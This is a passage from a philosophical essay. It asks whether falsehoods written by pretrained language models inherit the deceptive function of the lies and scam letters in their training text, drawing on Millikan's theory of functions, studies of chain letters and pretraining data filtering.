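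This is a good argument that prediction does not always produce world-directed functions, but it does not show that prediction never does. The text of the artificial language does not depend on anything outside it that a model could track. Anna's unwritten report, however, affects what she writes to her friend and to her manager, so keeping track of it can help a model predict her messages. In the Othello experiment, a model trained on bare symbols came to track a board that the text never described. Goldstein and Levinstein object that the rules of Othello amount to a kind of grammar that allows some sequences of moves and not others. So the experiment supports the possibility of functions that go beyond the surface of the text, but it is weak evidence that language models track facts about real people.

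According to *AI assertion*, a paper on whether AI systems can assert things, language models without further training do not produce outputs with descriptive functions. This would explain why a false sentence from such a model need not be a failed attempt to inform. It doesn't rule out a deceptive function, since the passion flower's imitation eggs describe nothing but have the function of misleading butterflies. But pretraining doesn't give the model's false sentences a deceptive function, because misleading people played no part in shaping the model. This holds whether the model tracks only the words that liars use, as Butlin's 2021 view implies, or may also track the lying, as Goldstein and Levinstein's view allows.

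### Is gradient descent selection?

So far the argument has assumed that gradient descent can give functions to what it produces. Goldstein and Levinstein think it can, because training tends to retain arrangements of parameters that reduce the loss, much as natural selection tends to retain traits that help animals reproduce. They admit that mutations are random whereas gradient descent changes parameters in a useful direction, but they don't think the difference matters. In both cases, they say, an optimising process defines a goal and separates normal from abnormal ways of pursuing it.

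They are probably right that randomness doesn't matter, but a direct function in Millikan's sense requires copying, and it requires competitors that lacked the trait and left fewer copies. After an update, the parameters are nearly the same as before because of how the update is calculated, and if the old parameters had been different, the new ones would have been different too. So each version of the model can fairly be called a copy of the one before it.

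The main difficulty is that an ordinary training run has no competing models. There is one model at each step, and it has one successor. When the program raised the score for "Monday", it calculated from a single model which small change would lower the loss, rather than trying out several models and discarding those that did worse. Engineers sometimes train several models and keep the best one, but this familiar kind of selection chooses between whole models, not between the parts inside one. On a strict reading of Millikan, then, it is doubtful that gradient descent gives the parts direct functions.

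Justin Garson and David Papineau would drop the requirement of copying. On their theory, things can also acquire functions by persisting when others in the same population do not. Their examples include the brain, where learning strengthens some connections between neurons and not others, without copying any of them. Their theory looks like a much better fit for a neural network. But Roloff, who leaves open whether such functions exist, thinks the hardest part of defending them is showing that selection acts within a clearly defined population.

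It is not obvious what the population would be in a language model. Individual parameters are easy to count, but ordinary gradient descent changes their values without removing any, so it's hard to say that some persisted and others didn't. Larger components, such as one that registers deceit, can grow stronger or fade away, but they may share parameters, and their boundaries are unclear.

Goldstein and Levinstein also describe a clearer case, from a much simpler task. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. At first the network memorised the answers, getting every training example right and most new ones wrong. Much later it developed a general method, which amounts to adding positions on a circle, and the memorised answers then disappeared. Here we can name two rival mechanisms and say which persisted.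 Doing the same would be far harder for a model that has learned to continue all kinds of human writing.

Millikan's own theory offers a way around the problem, because a model can have derived functions even if gradient descent is not selection. Engineers designed the training program to take any body of text and produce a model that predicts text of that kind. This is a relational function, like that of the sea otter's learning mechanism, with the training text in place of the mother's diet. A pretrained model therefore has the derived function of predicting such text, and a component that registers deceit has the derived function of helping the model do that. The training program can't pass on a function of misleading managers, because it doesn't have one unless the people who build or use it somehow supply it.

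The dispute over copying and persistence therefore bears on whether the component has a direct function, a persistence function or only a derived one. In each case, its function is to help predict what people write, including what liars write.

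## Does a copied lie keep the function its writer gave it?

Suppose a base model's training text included Anna's correspondence. An engineer who wants to see how well the training has gone gives the model the thread up to her manager's question about the report, and the model continues it with "I sent you the report on Monday," exactly as Anna did. Her sentence had the function of giving her manager a false belief. Pretraining gave the model no function of that kind, so if the copy has a deceptive function, it must come from Anna. (The engineer in this example doesn't want to mislead anyone. People who build or prompt models may have purposes that matter separately.)

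### Who produced the sentence?

Under Roloff's conditions, the model's sentence has the derived function of misleading a reader only if whatever produced it has the function of misleading readers, does so by producing such sentences, and produced this one in roughly its usual way.

If Anna is the producer, she did intend to mislead her manager with a sentence, but she didn't make the model's sentence in anything like the way people carry out such intentions. Her intention led her to type the email and played no further role once her manager had read it. The model's sentence exists because a company collected old emails, a training program adjusted some parameters, and a computer drew tokens at random according to their probabilities.

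If Anna had dictated the email to an assistant, it would still have been her lie, because getting someone else to write for you is an ordinary way of carrying out a purpose. So the involvement of other people and machines isn't the whole problem. The word "approximates" makes Roloff's condition loose, but not loose enough to cover a process that Anna neither used nor knew about. By contrast, a propagandist might publish false stories in the hope that companies will train models on them and that the models will repeat them. He would be using the training to reach readers, so the models' repetitions could well have the function he intended. But few of the liars in a model's training text had anything like this in mind.

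We can also treat the model as the producer. It made the sentence more or less as it always does, and if the sentence misled someone, the model would have misled them by means of it. But misleading people isn't the model's function. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) describes filling in missing words as the "proper function" of language models, and a model can do this well without anyone believing the result. So the model, not Anna, made this sentence, and it doesn't have the purpose she had.

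### Recordings, transcripts and actors

This doesn't mean that a lie always loses its deceptive function when a machine repeats it. Suppose Anna goes sailing on a working day and records a greeting on her office answering machine, "I'm ill in bed today." The machine isn't trying to deceive anyone, but a client who calls still hears a lie. The machine's function is to play whatever someone has recorded on it. People record greetings to tell callers things, so the playback is an ordinary way for Anna's purpose to reach a caller. If she had really been ill, the machine would have made the same sounds, but they would have had no deceptive function.

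Suppose Anna forgets to erase the greeting, and another client hears it a month later. He ends up with a false belief, but Anna only wanted people to think she was ill on the day she went sailing. Misleading this client does nothing for her, and the greeting is now just out of date. Years later the company sells the machine with the tape still in it, and the buyer presses a button to see whether it works. He hears a recording of Anna saying she is ill, but she isn't lying to him. The engineer who tests the base model is in much the same position as the buyer.

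A copy can also be accurate without keeping the original's function. Anna loses her job and sues, and a clerk copies her email into the court record so that the judge will know what she wrote. If the judge reads the email and concludes that she did send the report, he is wrong about the report, but the record has still served its purpose. A transcript puts her words in quotation marks and a model does not, but that isn't the important difference. A photocopy of the email has no quotation marks either, and it is still there to show the judge what she wrote.

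Finally, suppose that somebody turns the case into a play. The actress who plays Anna may have studied liars to deliver the line convincingly. Her performance has the function of showing the audience a woman telling a lie, and she doesn't want anyone in the theatre to believe that there is a report. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, also describe language models as playing characters that seem to have minds. They compare the models with Codsworth, a robot in the *Fallout* games whose voice comes from recordings of a man long dead. The robot seems to belong to a community of speakers, but in their view it is only reassembling samples of his speech. The comparison with an actress is imperfect, because she replaces Anna's purpose with one of her own, while a base model has no purpose towards an audience.

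All of these copies reproduce the lie faithfully, so accuracy can't determine whether a copy keeps the lie's deceptive function. The answering machine's copy keeps it because Anna is using the machine to reach the caller, but she isn't using the court record, the play or the language model to reach anyone.

### The case for inheritance

A defender of inheritance can object that a language model is tied to Anna's purpose much more closely than a tape is. A tape repeats her words whatever she meant by them, but a good model produces what the writer would have written next, which depends on what the writer is trying to do. If Anna's earlier messages had shown that she meant to admit the truth, the likely continuation would have been "I'm sorry, I haven't finished it." The model's function is relational, and the writer's purpose helps determine what the model has to match.

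A test in Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) seems to support the view that a copied lie keeps its function. The test is meant to show when a feature of the training text carries over into what a model writes. Roughly, a feature passes if the model would reliably produce text with the feature when its training text had it, and text without the feature when its training text lacked it. Lederman and Mahowald use the test for features like grammatical structure, and say that passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to carry over. But deceptiveness seems to pass too, since a model trained on the letters of con men will write like a con man, and a model trained on the letters of honest people mostly won't.

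Sea otters strengthen the case further. A pup that learns its diet from its mother ends up with a state that has the same function as hers, so matching can apparently pass on a function.

The example of a chameleon shows what is wrong with this argument. Suppose a tree's bark is brown because it contains tannins, which keep insects out. A chameleon settles on the bark and turns brown. The bark's function helps to explain what colour the skin has to be, since if the tree had protected itself with something pale, the chameleon would have turned pale. But the skin has the function of concealing the chameleon, which it gets from the mechanism that made it, and not the function of keeping insects out of the tree. In the same way, Anna's wish to fool her manager helps to determine which sentence the model ought to produce, but it doesn't follow that the model's sentence is for fooling him.

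The otter pup is not an exception. The pup's state has the function of getting it to eat urchins because its learning mechanism exists to feed it, and has fed earlier pups by matching their mothers' diets. The mother's habits determine only which food the pup learns to eat. For a model to get a deceptive function in this way, the training program would have to exist to mislead people, and to do so by matching what liars write.

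The defender might rightly point out that the chameleon copies only the colour of the bark, while the model copies everything about the lie that made it work. The model's sentence could therefore fool someone just as Anna's manager was fooled, which makes it more dangerous than a mere likeness would be. But an effect can be a function of a copy only if it helps explain why the copying happens. Suppose a chameleon's skin matched the bark so closely that it contained tannins, which kept insects away. Keeping insects away would be a side effect of the matching, unless it had helped chameleons with such skin leave more offspring.

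The chameleon example answers the argument from matching, but a model's lie could still have a deceptive function in other ways. Con men may have kept copying a certain wording because it fooled people, and the wording may keep the function of fooling people when a model copies it. Or the people who train or prompt a model may do so in order to deceive.

Some readers will still find it odd that two identical sentences, equally likely to fool the same person, should differ in function. Søgaard makes a similar complaint about theories on which human feedback connects a model's words to the world. A model might already be so good that feedback leaves it unchanged. The models with and without feedback would then be identical, yet only one could refer to things, which he thinks is absurd. But this is no more absurd than Millikan's verdict on your molecular double, and anyone who rejects that verdict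 will probably reject this one too. The result is less strange for sentences, since Anna could have written exactly the same email in good faith.

### What the words bring with them

Several philosophers think a model's words inherit their meaning, or at least their reference, from the training text. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," and then a text message with the same words from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, but the ants haven't said anything.

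Luke's knowledge of Peano doesn't explain the difference, because he may have read only one sentence about Peano, which makes the same mistake. His use of the name still refers to Peano because he got it from people who got it from other people, in a chain that goes back to the man himself. The words in a model's training text have histories of this kind too, so the fact that a model has only ever dealt with text doesn't show that its words fail to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that the words refer, since a model might not count as a member of the community that uses the name. They also leave aside the separate question of whether the model itself refers to anything.

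Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, defends a similar view and says more about a requirement that might exclude models. The philosopher Saul Kripke, whose theory of names both papers draw on, thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. If you hear about Napoleon and give the name to your pet aardvark, you aren't referring to the emperor when you call the aardvark by that name. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but argues that their words can refer anyway. For example, one possible reading of Kripke's requirement is that the speaker must not intend to use the name differently, which a model with no intentions would satisfy.

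In an example from Koch, Martha has lived on a remote island for years and has never heard of Barack Obama. The first person to tell her about him is a conspiracy theorist, who says that Obama was not born in the United States. When Martha repeats this, she is talking about Obama, even though everything she believes about him is false. If we add that the conspiracy theorist was lying, then Martha has taken over his words, what they refer to and the falsehood, but not his purpose, so she is mistaken and we wouldn't call her a liar.

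Grindrod argues for the same sort of inheritance from Millikan's theory. On this theory, a word is meaningful on a given occasion because it belongs to a lineage of uses and its stabilizing function helps to explain why it turns up again. The ants' tracks have no such history and look like words only by coincidence. But a model's training text is a record of people using words for their usual purposes, and the model puts a word where it does because of the patterns in those uses. The model needs no mental states for this. Grindrod admits that the stabilizing function explains a model's words rather differently from ours, since the explanation depends on a statistical analysis of an enormous amount of past usage.

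He also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Some people who use a name have dealt with the thing it names and can add new information about it. Everyone else only consumes the information already in circulation, as we all do with the names of the long dead. Models are always consumers. Grindrod mentions that an influential ancient historian might have put a falsehood about Aristotle into circulation. If the historian did this deliberately, everyone who has innocently repeated it since is in Martha's position, and so is a model that learned from them.

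Grindrod thinks this sort of inheritance requires some grasp of why people use the words they do, so a very simple program that picks each word by looking only at the word before it doesn't qualify. Lederman and Mahowald require less. On their view, if a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier, the words on the copy still mean what they meant on the page, and single words that a program copies at random from a book keep their meanings too. But any sentence that program produces is a fluke and doesn't count as meaningful, because nothing binds the words together. Lederman and Mahowald's view seems closer to Millikan's notion of copying. Modern language models meet both standards.

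Meaning can pass to the model even though Anna's purpose does not. The stabilizing function of "report" or of the indicative belongs to a lineage, so any copy in the lineage has it, whoever or whatever makes the copy. The deceptive function belonged to Anna's email because of how and why she produced it, and a model that copies her words doesn't repeat what she did with them.

### Do the outputs mean anything?

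Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that even literal meaning carries over to a model's output. They argue that words mean something on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a bat for hitting balls. Most of us would still say that Sita has said something false, and only what she meant by "bat" could make it false. They think the point holds generally, since the same marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and something has to determine which one the speaker is using.

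The intentions needn't be conscious. Sita's thought about the animal only has to lead her to use the word. But on their view, nothing in a model plays this role. The model learns only from tokens, and the tokens for "bat" are the same whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind. Its output seems meaningful because we treat it as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it what they call "ersatz meaning".

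Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful, because the copier leaves the author's text as it was, but they object to extending this to text that a model composes. English* is an imagined language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and the words in its texts follow exactly the same statistical patterns as in ours. A model trained on these texts would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English, and would write the same sentences. They conclude that, contrary to Lederman and Mahowald, models are not sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

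This is a good objection to the idea that models keep track of meaning, but a weaker one to the idea that their words inherit it. A photocopier would also make the same marks from a page of English* as from a page of English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meanings. Someone who thinks that words get their meanings from their histories can say that the model trained on English* writes English*.

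Baggio and Murphy's point about ambiguity is harder to answer, especially for Anna's email, where the meaning of "I", "you", "the report" and "Monday" depends on who is writing to whom, and when. They accept that a name like "Peano" can inherit its reference, but think this works for only a narrow class of words. They doubt that "I" or "here" in a model's output refers to anyone or anywhere, because the model doesn't occupy a place in the world as a speaker does. If they are right, the model's sentence about the report is neither true nor false, because its "I" refers to nobody. One could reply that "I" refers to whoever wrote the earlier messages in the thread. That is plausible if Anna really wrote them, but not if the engineer made them up. So it is safer to call a model's sentence false when it is about Obama's birthplace than when it is about Anna's report.

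### Closer to error than to lying

Suppose that the words keep their literal functions when a base model repeats the conspiracy theorist's sentence about Obama. The model's sentence then has the stabilizing function of giving readers a true belief, which it can't do because it is false. The conspiracy theorist's sentence failed at this too, but it also had the function of misleading Martha, and it succeeded. The model's sentence may mislead whoever receives it, as a capuchin's mistaken alarm call may, but misleading them isn't its function.

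The copied lie is not quite an ordinary mistake either. The capuchin mistook something harmless for a predator, and Martha believed what she was told, but the model may have made no error. It was trained to predict what people write, and the conspiracy theorist did write this sentence. The failure is in the sentence itself, which resembles Anna's answering machine greeting a month after she went sailing. The greeting has the form of a statement and is false, but nobody is using it to deceive any longer.

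Origgi and Sperber think that a sentence's function is to give evidence of what the speaker means. On their view, a base model's sentences would fail at this because they have no speaker. Its true sentences would therefore be just as defective as its false ones, and neither would be lies.

### Hale's alibi and new excuses

If the engineer gives the base model two chapters of the detective novel, it might itself write Hale's line, "I was at home all evening." The novelist's purpose doesn't carry over to the model's sentence, for the same reason that Anna's didn't. Whether the sentence is a failed attempt to state a fact depends on what makes something a story. If storytelling is a convention, signaled to readers by things like chapter headings, a model can inherit it along with the other conventions of language, and Hale's line doesn't have the function of making anybody believe he was at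 home. If a story needs an author who means to tell one, the model's chapter isn't a story, and we would have to count Hale's alibi as a failed attempt to state a fact. That is hard to believe, which is some reason to prefer the view that storytelling is a convention.

An email thread is a harder case, because novels contain emails too. The few messages in the engineer's prompt might come from an office or from a story about one. We could ask a human writer which it was, but with a base model there may be no answer. If there isn't, it is indeterminate whether "I sent you the report on Monday" is a failed statement or a line of fiction. The sentence doesn't have the function of deceiving anyone on either reading.

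So far the model has copied sentences that somebody else wrote, but much of what a base model writes is new. It might answer Anna's manager with "The courier collected it on Monday, and the depot has confirmed delivery," though nobody in the training text wrote those words. Lederman and Mahowald explain how a new sentence like this can be meaningful. They imagine a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another, chosen at random from its stock of text. Given a sentence about Shakespeare's birth, it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564." Perhaps nobody has had this thought before, but the sentence is meaningful, and it is false. The name comes from one part of the text and the structure from another, and the program reliably preserves the structure. If something similar holds for language models, the excuse about the courier has its literal function even though no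 one wrote it before.

The case for an inherited deceptive function, however, is weaker for the courier. When the model repeated Anna's sentence, there was at least a real liar whose purpose might have come with it. For the courier, the defender of inheritance has to appeal to what a liar *would* have written in this position. But a hypothetical liar can't give a real sentence a function, and neither can Hale.

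The combined intentions of the liars in the training text don't seem to give the lie its function. The liars wanted different people to believe different things, and none of them wanted anyone to believe anything about this courier. The model mostly learned a way of writing from them, including phrases that one liar had borrowed from another. Those phrases are a more promising source of a deceptive function. If liars kept borrowing them because they helped deceive people, the wording itself would have that function.

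## Can a deceptive text that spread by fooling people pass its function to a model?

Anna made up her excuse for one occasion, but if con men kept reusing the wording of the letter about the dead relative because it fooled readers, then that wording has a direct function of fooling them. Suppose a base model is trained on text that includes many versions of this letter. An engineer gives the model the first half of one, and it adds, "The bank will release the funds on receipt of a small fee." The engineer isn't trying to mislead anyone, so if the sentence has a deceptive function, that function must come from the con men's copying.

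By Millikan's condition on copies, the model's sentence must reproduce what enabled earlier sentences to fool people, and it must exist because they did.

### Is the model's sentence a copy?

Millikan also counts training someone to follow a convention as copying it, as long as the copy would have been different if the original had been. Set phrases easily meet this condition. If con men had always written "a modest fee", the model would probably have learned that phrase instead.

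Copying by a training program should count as reproduction, even though Millikan (2021), in *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes*, describes memes as things that spread because people copy them, such as proverbs, tunes and fashions. Her general definition of reproduction doesn't mention people, and it has to cover genes.

It is harder to say which earlier sentences the model has copied. When someone raises a hand at a meeting, she may be voting or asking to speak. For Millikan, what she is doing depends on which earlier hand-raisings caused this one and served as its models. Real banks also write about releasing funds, and "on receipt of" is stock business English. If the model would have written the sentence just as readily without any scam letters in its training text, then the sentence descends from the letters of honest banks. We could in principle check by removing the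 scam letters, retraining the model and measuring how far the probability of the sentence falls. The answer will usually be a matter of degree, because every passage in the training text adjusts the same parameters.

A copy can also have more than one original. Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, worked out a family tree for 33 versions of a chain letter collected between 1980 and 1995. They measured how closely two letters were related by how much space they saved by compressing them together instead of separately. One version combined details from two branches of the tree, so its writer apparently had two letters at hand. It still belongs to the family, and so would a letter in which a model combined phrases from several scams.

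### Ninety copies to ten

Suppose con men try two versions of the sentence about the fee. Version X is "The bank will release the funds on receipt of a small fee," and version Y is "Pay the fee and you get the funds." They send each version to 1,000 readers. Nine people believe X and pay, and one believes Y and pays. For each payment, the con men write ten new letters using the version that worked and post them on websites. A company later collects these hundred letters for pretraining. Ninety contain X and ten contain Y, but the letters are otherwise the same.

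Pretraining pushes a model towards the frequencies in its text, so a model that has learned these letters well gives X a probability of 0.9 and Y 0.1. If the two versions had fooled equally many people, the company would have collected fifty of each, and the model would have learned 0.5 for both. X's greater success therefore raised the model's probability of writing it from 0.5 to 0.9. Nobody has reacted to anything the model wrote, but the reactions of the con men's readers help explain why it writes X.

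The same split could also have come about by chance. Suppose the con men start with one letter of each kind, and everyone who joins the trade copies a letter picked at random from those in circulation. By the time there are 100 letters, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. Twenty of these 99 splits are at least as uneven as 90 to 10, so a split this lopsided would turn up about one time in five. The model would still learn 0.9 and 0.1, but X's lead would not be due to fooling people. In Sober's terms, there would have been no selection for fooling them. We can't tell from the frequencies in the training text which of these histories is the true one.

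### How chain letters and rumours spread

The chain letters that Bennett and colleagues studied promise good luck to people who pass them on and threaten disaster to people who don't. The researchers suspect that people photocopied each letter until it was barely legible, then retyped it and introduced mistakes. The 33 versions give 25 different names for the letter's original author, and the sum that one character received changed from $775,000 to $7,755,000 and then to $7,755. But the parts that a letter needed to keep circulating did not change.

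This may be because those parts worked on readers, but people who retype a letter also correct mistakes that spoil its sense. At some point "General Welch" who "lost his life" became "Gene Welch" who "lost his wife", and later in the sentence "before his death" became "before her death" to match. Mistakes in names and sums of money are easy to overlook because they don't affect the meaning. A threat might therefore have survived because it made sense, whether or not anybody believed it.

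Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014), in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, used far more data, tracing 4,087 texts that Facebook users copied into over 460 million posts between 2009 and 2011. For one of these texts, a slogan about health care, 11 per cent of the copies contained a change. The researchers compared the popularity of different versions with a mathematical model in which every post is equally likely to be copied, whatever it says. The model fitted most of the texts closely, so most versions seem to have become common or rare largely by chance, much as X did in the second history.

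Some wordings did help posts spread, though. Some versions said that, for example, 95 per cent of readers wouldn't copy the text but the admirable few would. These versions averaged about 11 copies each, compared with about 7 for all versions. The percentages were presumably made up, but readers could ignore them and copy the post to show that they were among the admirable few. The wording could therefore have the function of getting people to copy it without the function of making them believe the number, like the scam letter that made money through pity.

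One text about an abducted child is closer to a successful scam. Versions with the same car and number plate placed the abduction in Edmonton, Kentucky, in Edmonton, Canada, in Quebec and in "Washington", and at most one of these can have been right. Many people probably passed the alert on because they believed that a child was in danger, so the readers it fooled made the new copies. But the alert also told readers that three seconds wouldn't kill them, which might persuade someone who doubted it to pass it on anyway. Adamic and colleagues counted copies and did not measure belief, so their figures can't show how much of the alert's success came from fooling people.

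Copying of this kind may also be less common now. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) points out that social network users can press a "Share" button instead of copying and pasting. Sharing doesn't introduce typing mistakes or small rewrites, so there should be fewer competing versions of a rumour.

### Deduplication and filtering

Companies usually delete repeated text, or deduplicate it, before training a model. If the ninety letters with X are identical and so are the ten with Y, deleting exact repeats leaves one of each. The model then learns a probability of 0.5 for each, and X's greater success at fooling people no longer affects what it writes. Success may still explain why the model writes X or Y and not some version Z that the con men dropped because it fooled nobody. But if the collection included even one letter with Z, the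 model would give Z the same probability as the other two.

Real copies often vary more than this. Bennett and colleagues received 36 letters in English, in 33 versions, so deleting exact repeats would have removed only three. If every con man changes the name of the dead relative, all hundred letters in the example are different, so the split stays at 90 to 10.

Most copies on Facebook were exact, but Adamic and colleagues found that the more copies a version had, the more altered copies it produced. Suppose that 11 per cent of the con men's letters contain a change outside the sentence about the fee, just as 11 per cent of the health-care posts were altered. About ten of the ninety letters with X would then be altered, and about one of the ten with Y. Deleting exact repeats would leave eleven letters with X and two with Y, and the model would give X a probability of about 0.85.

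Some programs go further and delete texts that are merely similar. If such a program keeps only the first letter it reads out of the hundred, that letter has a 90 per cent chance of containing X. X's success in fooling readers then affects only how likely the model is to learn the version that contains it.

Companies also filter text for quality. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) cut 1.64 trillion tokens from the web to 200 billion by removing duplicates and applying simple rules, such as those that catch odd word lengths and repetition. They then used a small model to sort the remaining pages by format, and found that pages of spam or advertising contained 2.2 per cent of the remaining tokens.

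Two further filters each kept about 30 billion tokens. One favours pages with educational value, and the other favours pages that resemble a reference collection, mostly of conversations with the language model GPT-4. Spam and advertising made up 0.5 per cent of the text kept by the first filter and 1.4 per cent of the text kept by the second. By that measure, the first filter kept about 3 per cent of the spam and the second about 10 per cent, while each kept about 15 per cent of the text as a whole.

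These figures only roughly indicate how much deceptive text survives. The category includes honest advertisements and pages with no apparent purpose, and a planted review would probably count as a user review. Neither filter checks whether a page has ever deceived anyone. The filters may remove a clumsy scam and keep a polished one, which would raise X's share if X is the better written of the two.

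Filters can also change the context in which the wording appears in a model's training data. A filter for educational value might remove all hundred letters but keep a police page that quotes X as a warning. If the police chose X because it had fooled more people than any other version, the model still learns X because X fooled people.

### Does the function survive the copying?

The quotation on the police page meets the condition on copies, at least as roughly stated. It reproduces the wording that fooled people, and it is on the page because they were fooled. It therefore seems to have the function of fooling readers, although the police put it there to keep readers from being fooled.

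Millikan could accept this result. Like an actor's line in a sketch, the quoted sentence might have one function from its wording and an opposing one from the police. But suppose a careless reader takes the quotation for a real offer and believes it. On Artiga and Paternotte's definition, the quotation would have deceived him, which seems the wrong thing to say about a police warning. We could avoid this by saying that the purpose of the police overrides the function of the wording, as Millikan thinks sarcasm does. But the base model's letter would still have its deceptive function, because a base model has no purpose of its own that could override the con men's.

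If a model's words inherit their stabilizing functions, as Grindrod argues, it is hard to deny that the deceptive function passes to the model too. On Grindrod's view, "bank" keeps its function even though nobody had to understand the model's own words during pretraining, so the sentence about the fee shouldn't lose its function just because nobody believed the model's own letters. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can consistently reject both conclusions, since they deny that a model's output means anything.

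The best argument that the function is lost is that the copying no longer depends on anyone being fooled. Millikan says that people may imitate some patterns blindly, not because of any function the patterns perform, and that there is no sharp line between functional conventions and mere habit. Pretraining is blind in this way, since the model would have learned X just as well if con men had copied it for its rhythm rather than because it fooled people. Perhaps fooling readers is only a side effect of a model's accuracy, just as keeping insects away was only a side effect for the chameleon with tannins in its skin.

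There are two replies to this. First, a wording can spread only if something copies it, whereas trees don't spread their bark by getting chameleons to match it. So the model's copy has a better claim to belong to the wording's lineage than the chameleon's skin has to belong to the bark's. Second, a thing can keep its function even if the process that copies it is insensitive to that function. A cell copies a gene regardless of what the gene does, yet eyes are for seeing because animals with better sight left more copies of their genes. The letters that the gang's honest clerk copied also kept their deceptive function, and the same could be true of what a model writes.

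The clerk's letters, however, go out to readers, and the gang will stop using a version that brings in no money. The letters a base model writes for an engineer are not selected in this way. Whether this matters depends on how long a function can last without further selection. Millikan writes that copying "depends or has depended" on the function, which suggests that past success is enough. On Godfrey-Smith's theory, a function depends on recent selection, so it can lapse if it stops affecting what survives.

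If X spread because it fooled people, its wording probably still has that function when written by a model that learned it from the con men's own letters. The model is like the first fish born after a flood sweeps their parents into a completely dark cave. Their eyes are surely still for seeing, although they will never see anything. This is much less clear after thousands of generations in which sight has helped no fish to survive. Similarly, suppose a company trains a second model on the first model's letters and a third on the second's, while nobody sends money or even reads the letters. Each new copy of X is then further from the last reader it fooled, and eventually X will be only a habit of wording with no deceptive function, though Millikan's theory doesn't specify exactly when.

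## Can developers or users give a pretrained model's falsehoods a function?

So far, the person running the base model has been an engineer who doesn't care what readers believe. But most people who build or use a language model want something from its text, and their purposes could give a false sentence a function that it didn't get from pretraining or from the liars in the training text.

### What makers intend

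Millikan holds that a tool has the functions its maker intended, even if it is the first of its kind and doesn't work. Her example is the train brake that Christopher Robin builds with a bit of string. He says that it's a very good brake but hasn't worked yet, and she points out that this is funny because he calls it very good, not because he calls it a brake. On her theory, the maker's intention has the function of bringing about what the maker intends, and the tool gets its function from that intention, as Anna's email did from hers.

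Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, uses the same idea to explain how a model's sentences can be true or false. His examples are a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" and a printer that reports that its cartridge is getting low. Neither device has intentions, but their designers built them to produce true statements, and they do so when they work as intended. Wheeler considers ChatGPT a device of this kind because its designers meant it to answer people's questions with true sentences, and they largely succeeded.

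He rejects Koch's view that a model's names refer because the model picked them up from the people who wrote its training text. For Wheeler, the text only supplies data about which words follow which, just as his own philosophy books would supply data to somebody counting how often "and" occurs in them. He does accept that people must have written the text on purpose. If an exact duplicate of a language model came together by accident, its sentences would not be true. (Some of his support comes from asking ChatGPT how it works, which is weak evidence, but the argument about design doesn't need it.)

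A company's general purpose of informing people could apply to each answer its model writes, even though nobody at the company has read most of them. Wheeler describes a similar case. He shares an email account with his son, who is also called Samuel, and their bank's computer sends messages addressed to "SAMUEL". No one at the bank was thinking of either man, but the general intentions of its programmers and staff are enough to make each message refer to one of them.

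On this view, a false answer from ChatGPT is like a thermostat showing the wrong temperature. But ChatGPT has had a good deal of training after pretraining. For a base model, the purpose for which people offer it matters.

### The same lie as a success and as a failure

Suppose a company releases a base model for researchers who study how people write. A researcher gives it Anna's correspondence, and it writes the falsehood "I sent you the report on Monday." The model is supposed to write what a person in Anna's position would probably write, so that the researcher can see how such people write. By Roloff's conditions, the sentence has the derived function of showing her this, and it succeeds. "I'm sorry, I haven't finished it" would have been more honest, but a less typical example of what such people write.

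A second company puts the same model, with no further training, on a website where visitors can ask questions. A program places each question after the word "Question" and adds the word "Answer", and the model continues from there. A visitor asks whether Barack Obama was born in the United States, and the model writes that he wasn't. That sentence may be a good prediction of what people write on pages like this one, but it fails as an answer because the company wants its visitors to learn the truth. Though the sentence may have begun as somebody's lie, the company's purpose makes it an unsuccessful attempt to inform.

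It is unclear whether the company's purpose is enough to change what the model is for. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, agree that functions can change. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but after children began playing with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and improved it for play by adding colours and moulds. By contrast, WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company doesn't seem to have reworked the basic product for that purpose, so Grzankowski et al. say it is still just a water displacer.

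They think language models are like Play-Doh because engineers train them after pretraining to answer questions, give advice and tell jokes. But by their reasoning, the unaltered base model on the website is like WD-40, because it is a text predictor that people happen to use for answers.

Marc Artiga, who proposed the functional definition of deception with Paternotte, is more permissive. He argues in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* that a typical artifact function has two sources. People have reproduced things of that type partly because of a certain effect, and someone who controls the thing designs it, makes it or uses it for that effect. Either source is enough for a function, but a function with only one of them is marginal. The second source requires control, so you don't give the Eiffel Tower a new function by deciding in your living room that it is a giant bird's nest.

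The company does control its copy of the model, so on Artiga's theory answering questions is one of the model's functions, though a marginal one. The model can have this function even if it performs it badly. The homeopathic remedy Oscillococcinum contains one part of duck offal to 10⁴⁰⁰ parts of water. Scientists who complain that it cures nothing assume that it is meant to cure people, just as people who complain that a base model gives unreliable answers assume that it is meant to answer questions.

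Artiga notes that, unlike Millikan, he thinks a user's intention can give an object a function. Millikan distinguishes the function *of* a thing from what it functions *as*, so a rock may function as a paperweight without that being its function. *Doing Things with Things*, a book on the design and use of everyday objects, includes an argument that even a designer's intention isn't enough to give an object a function.

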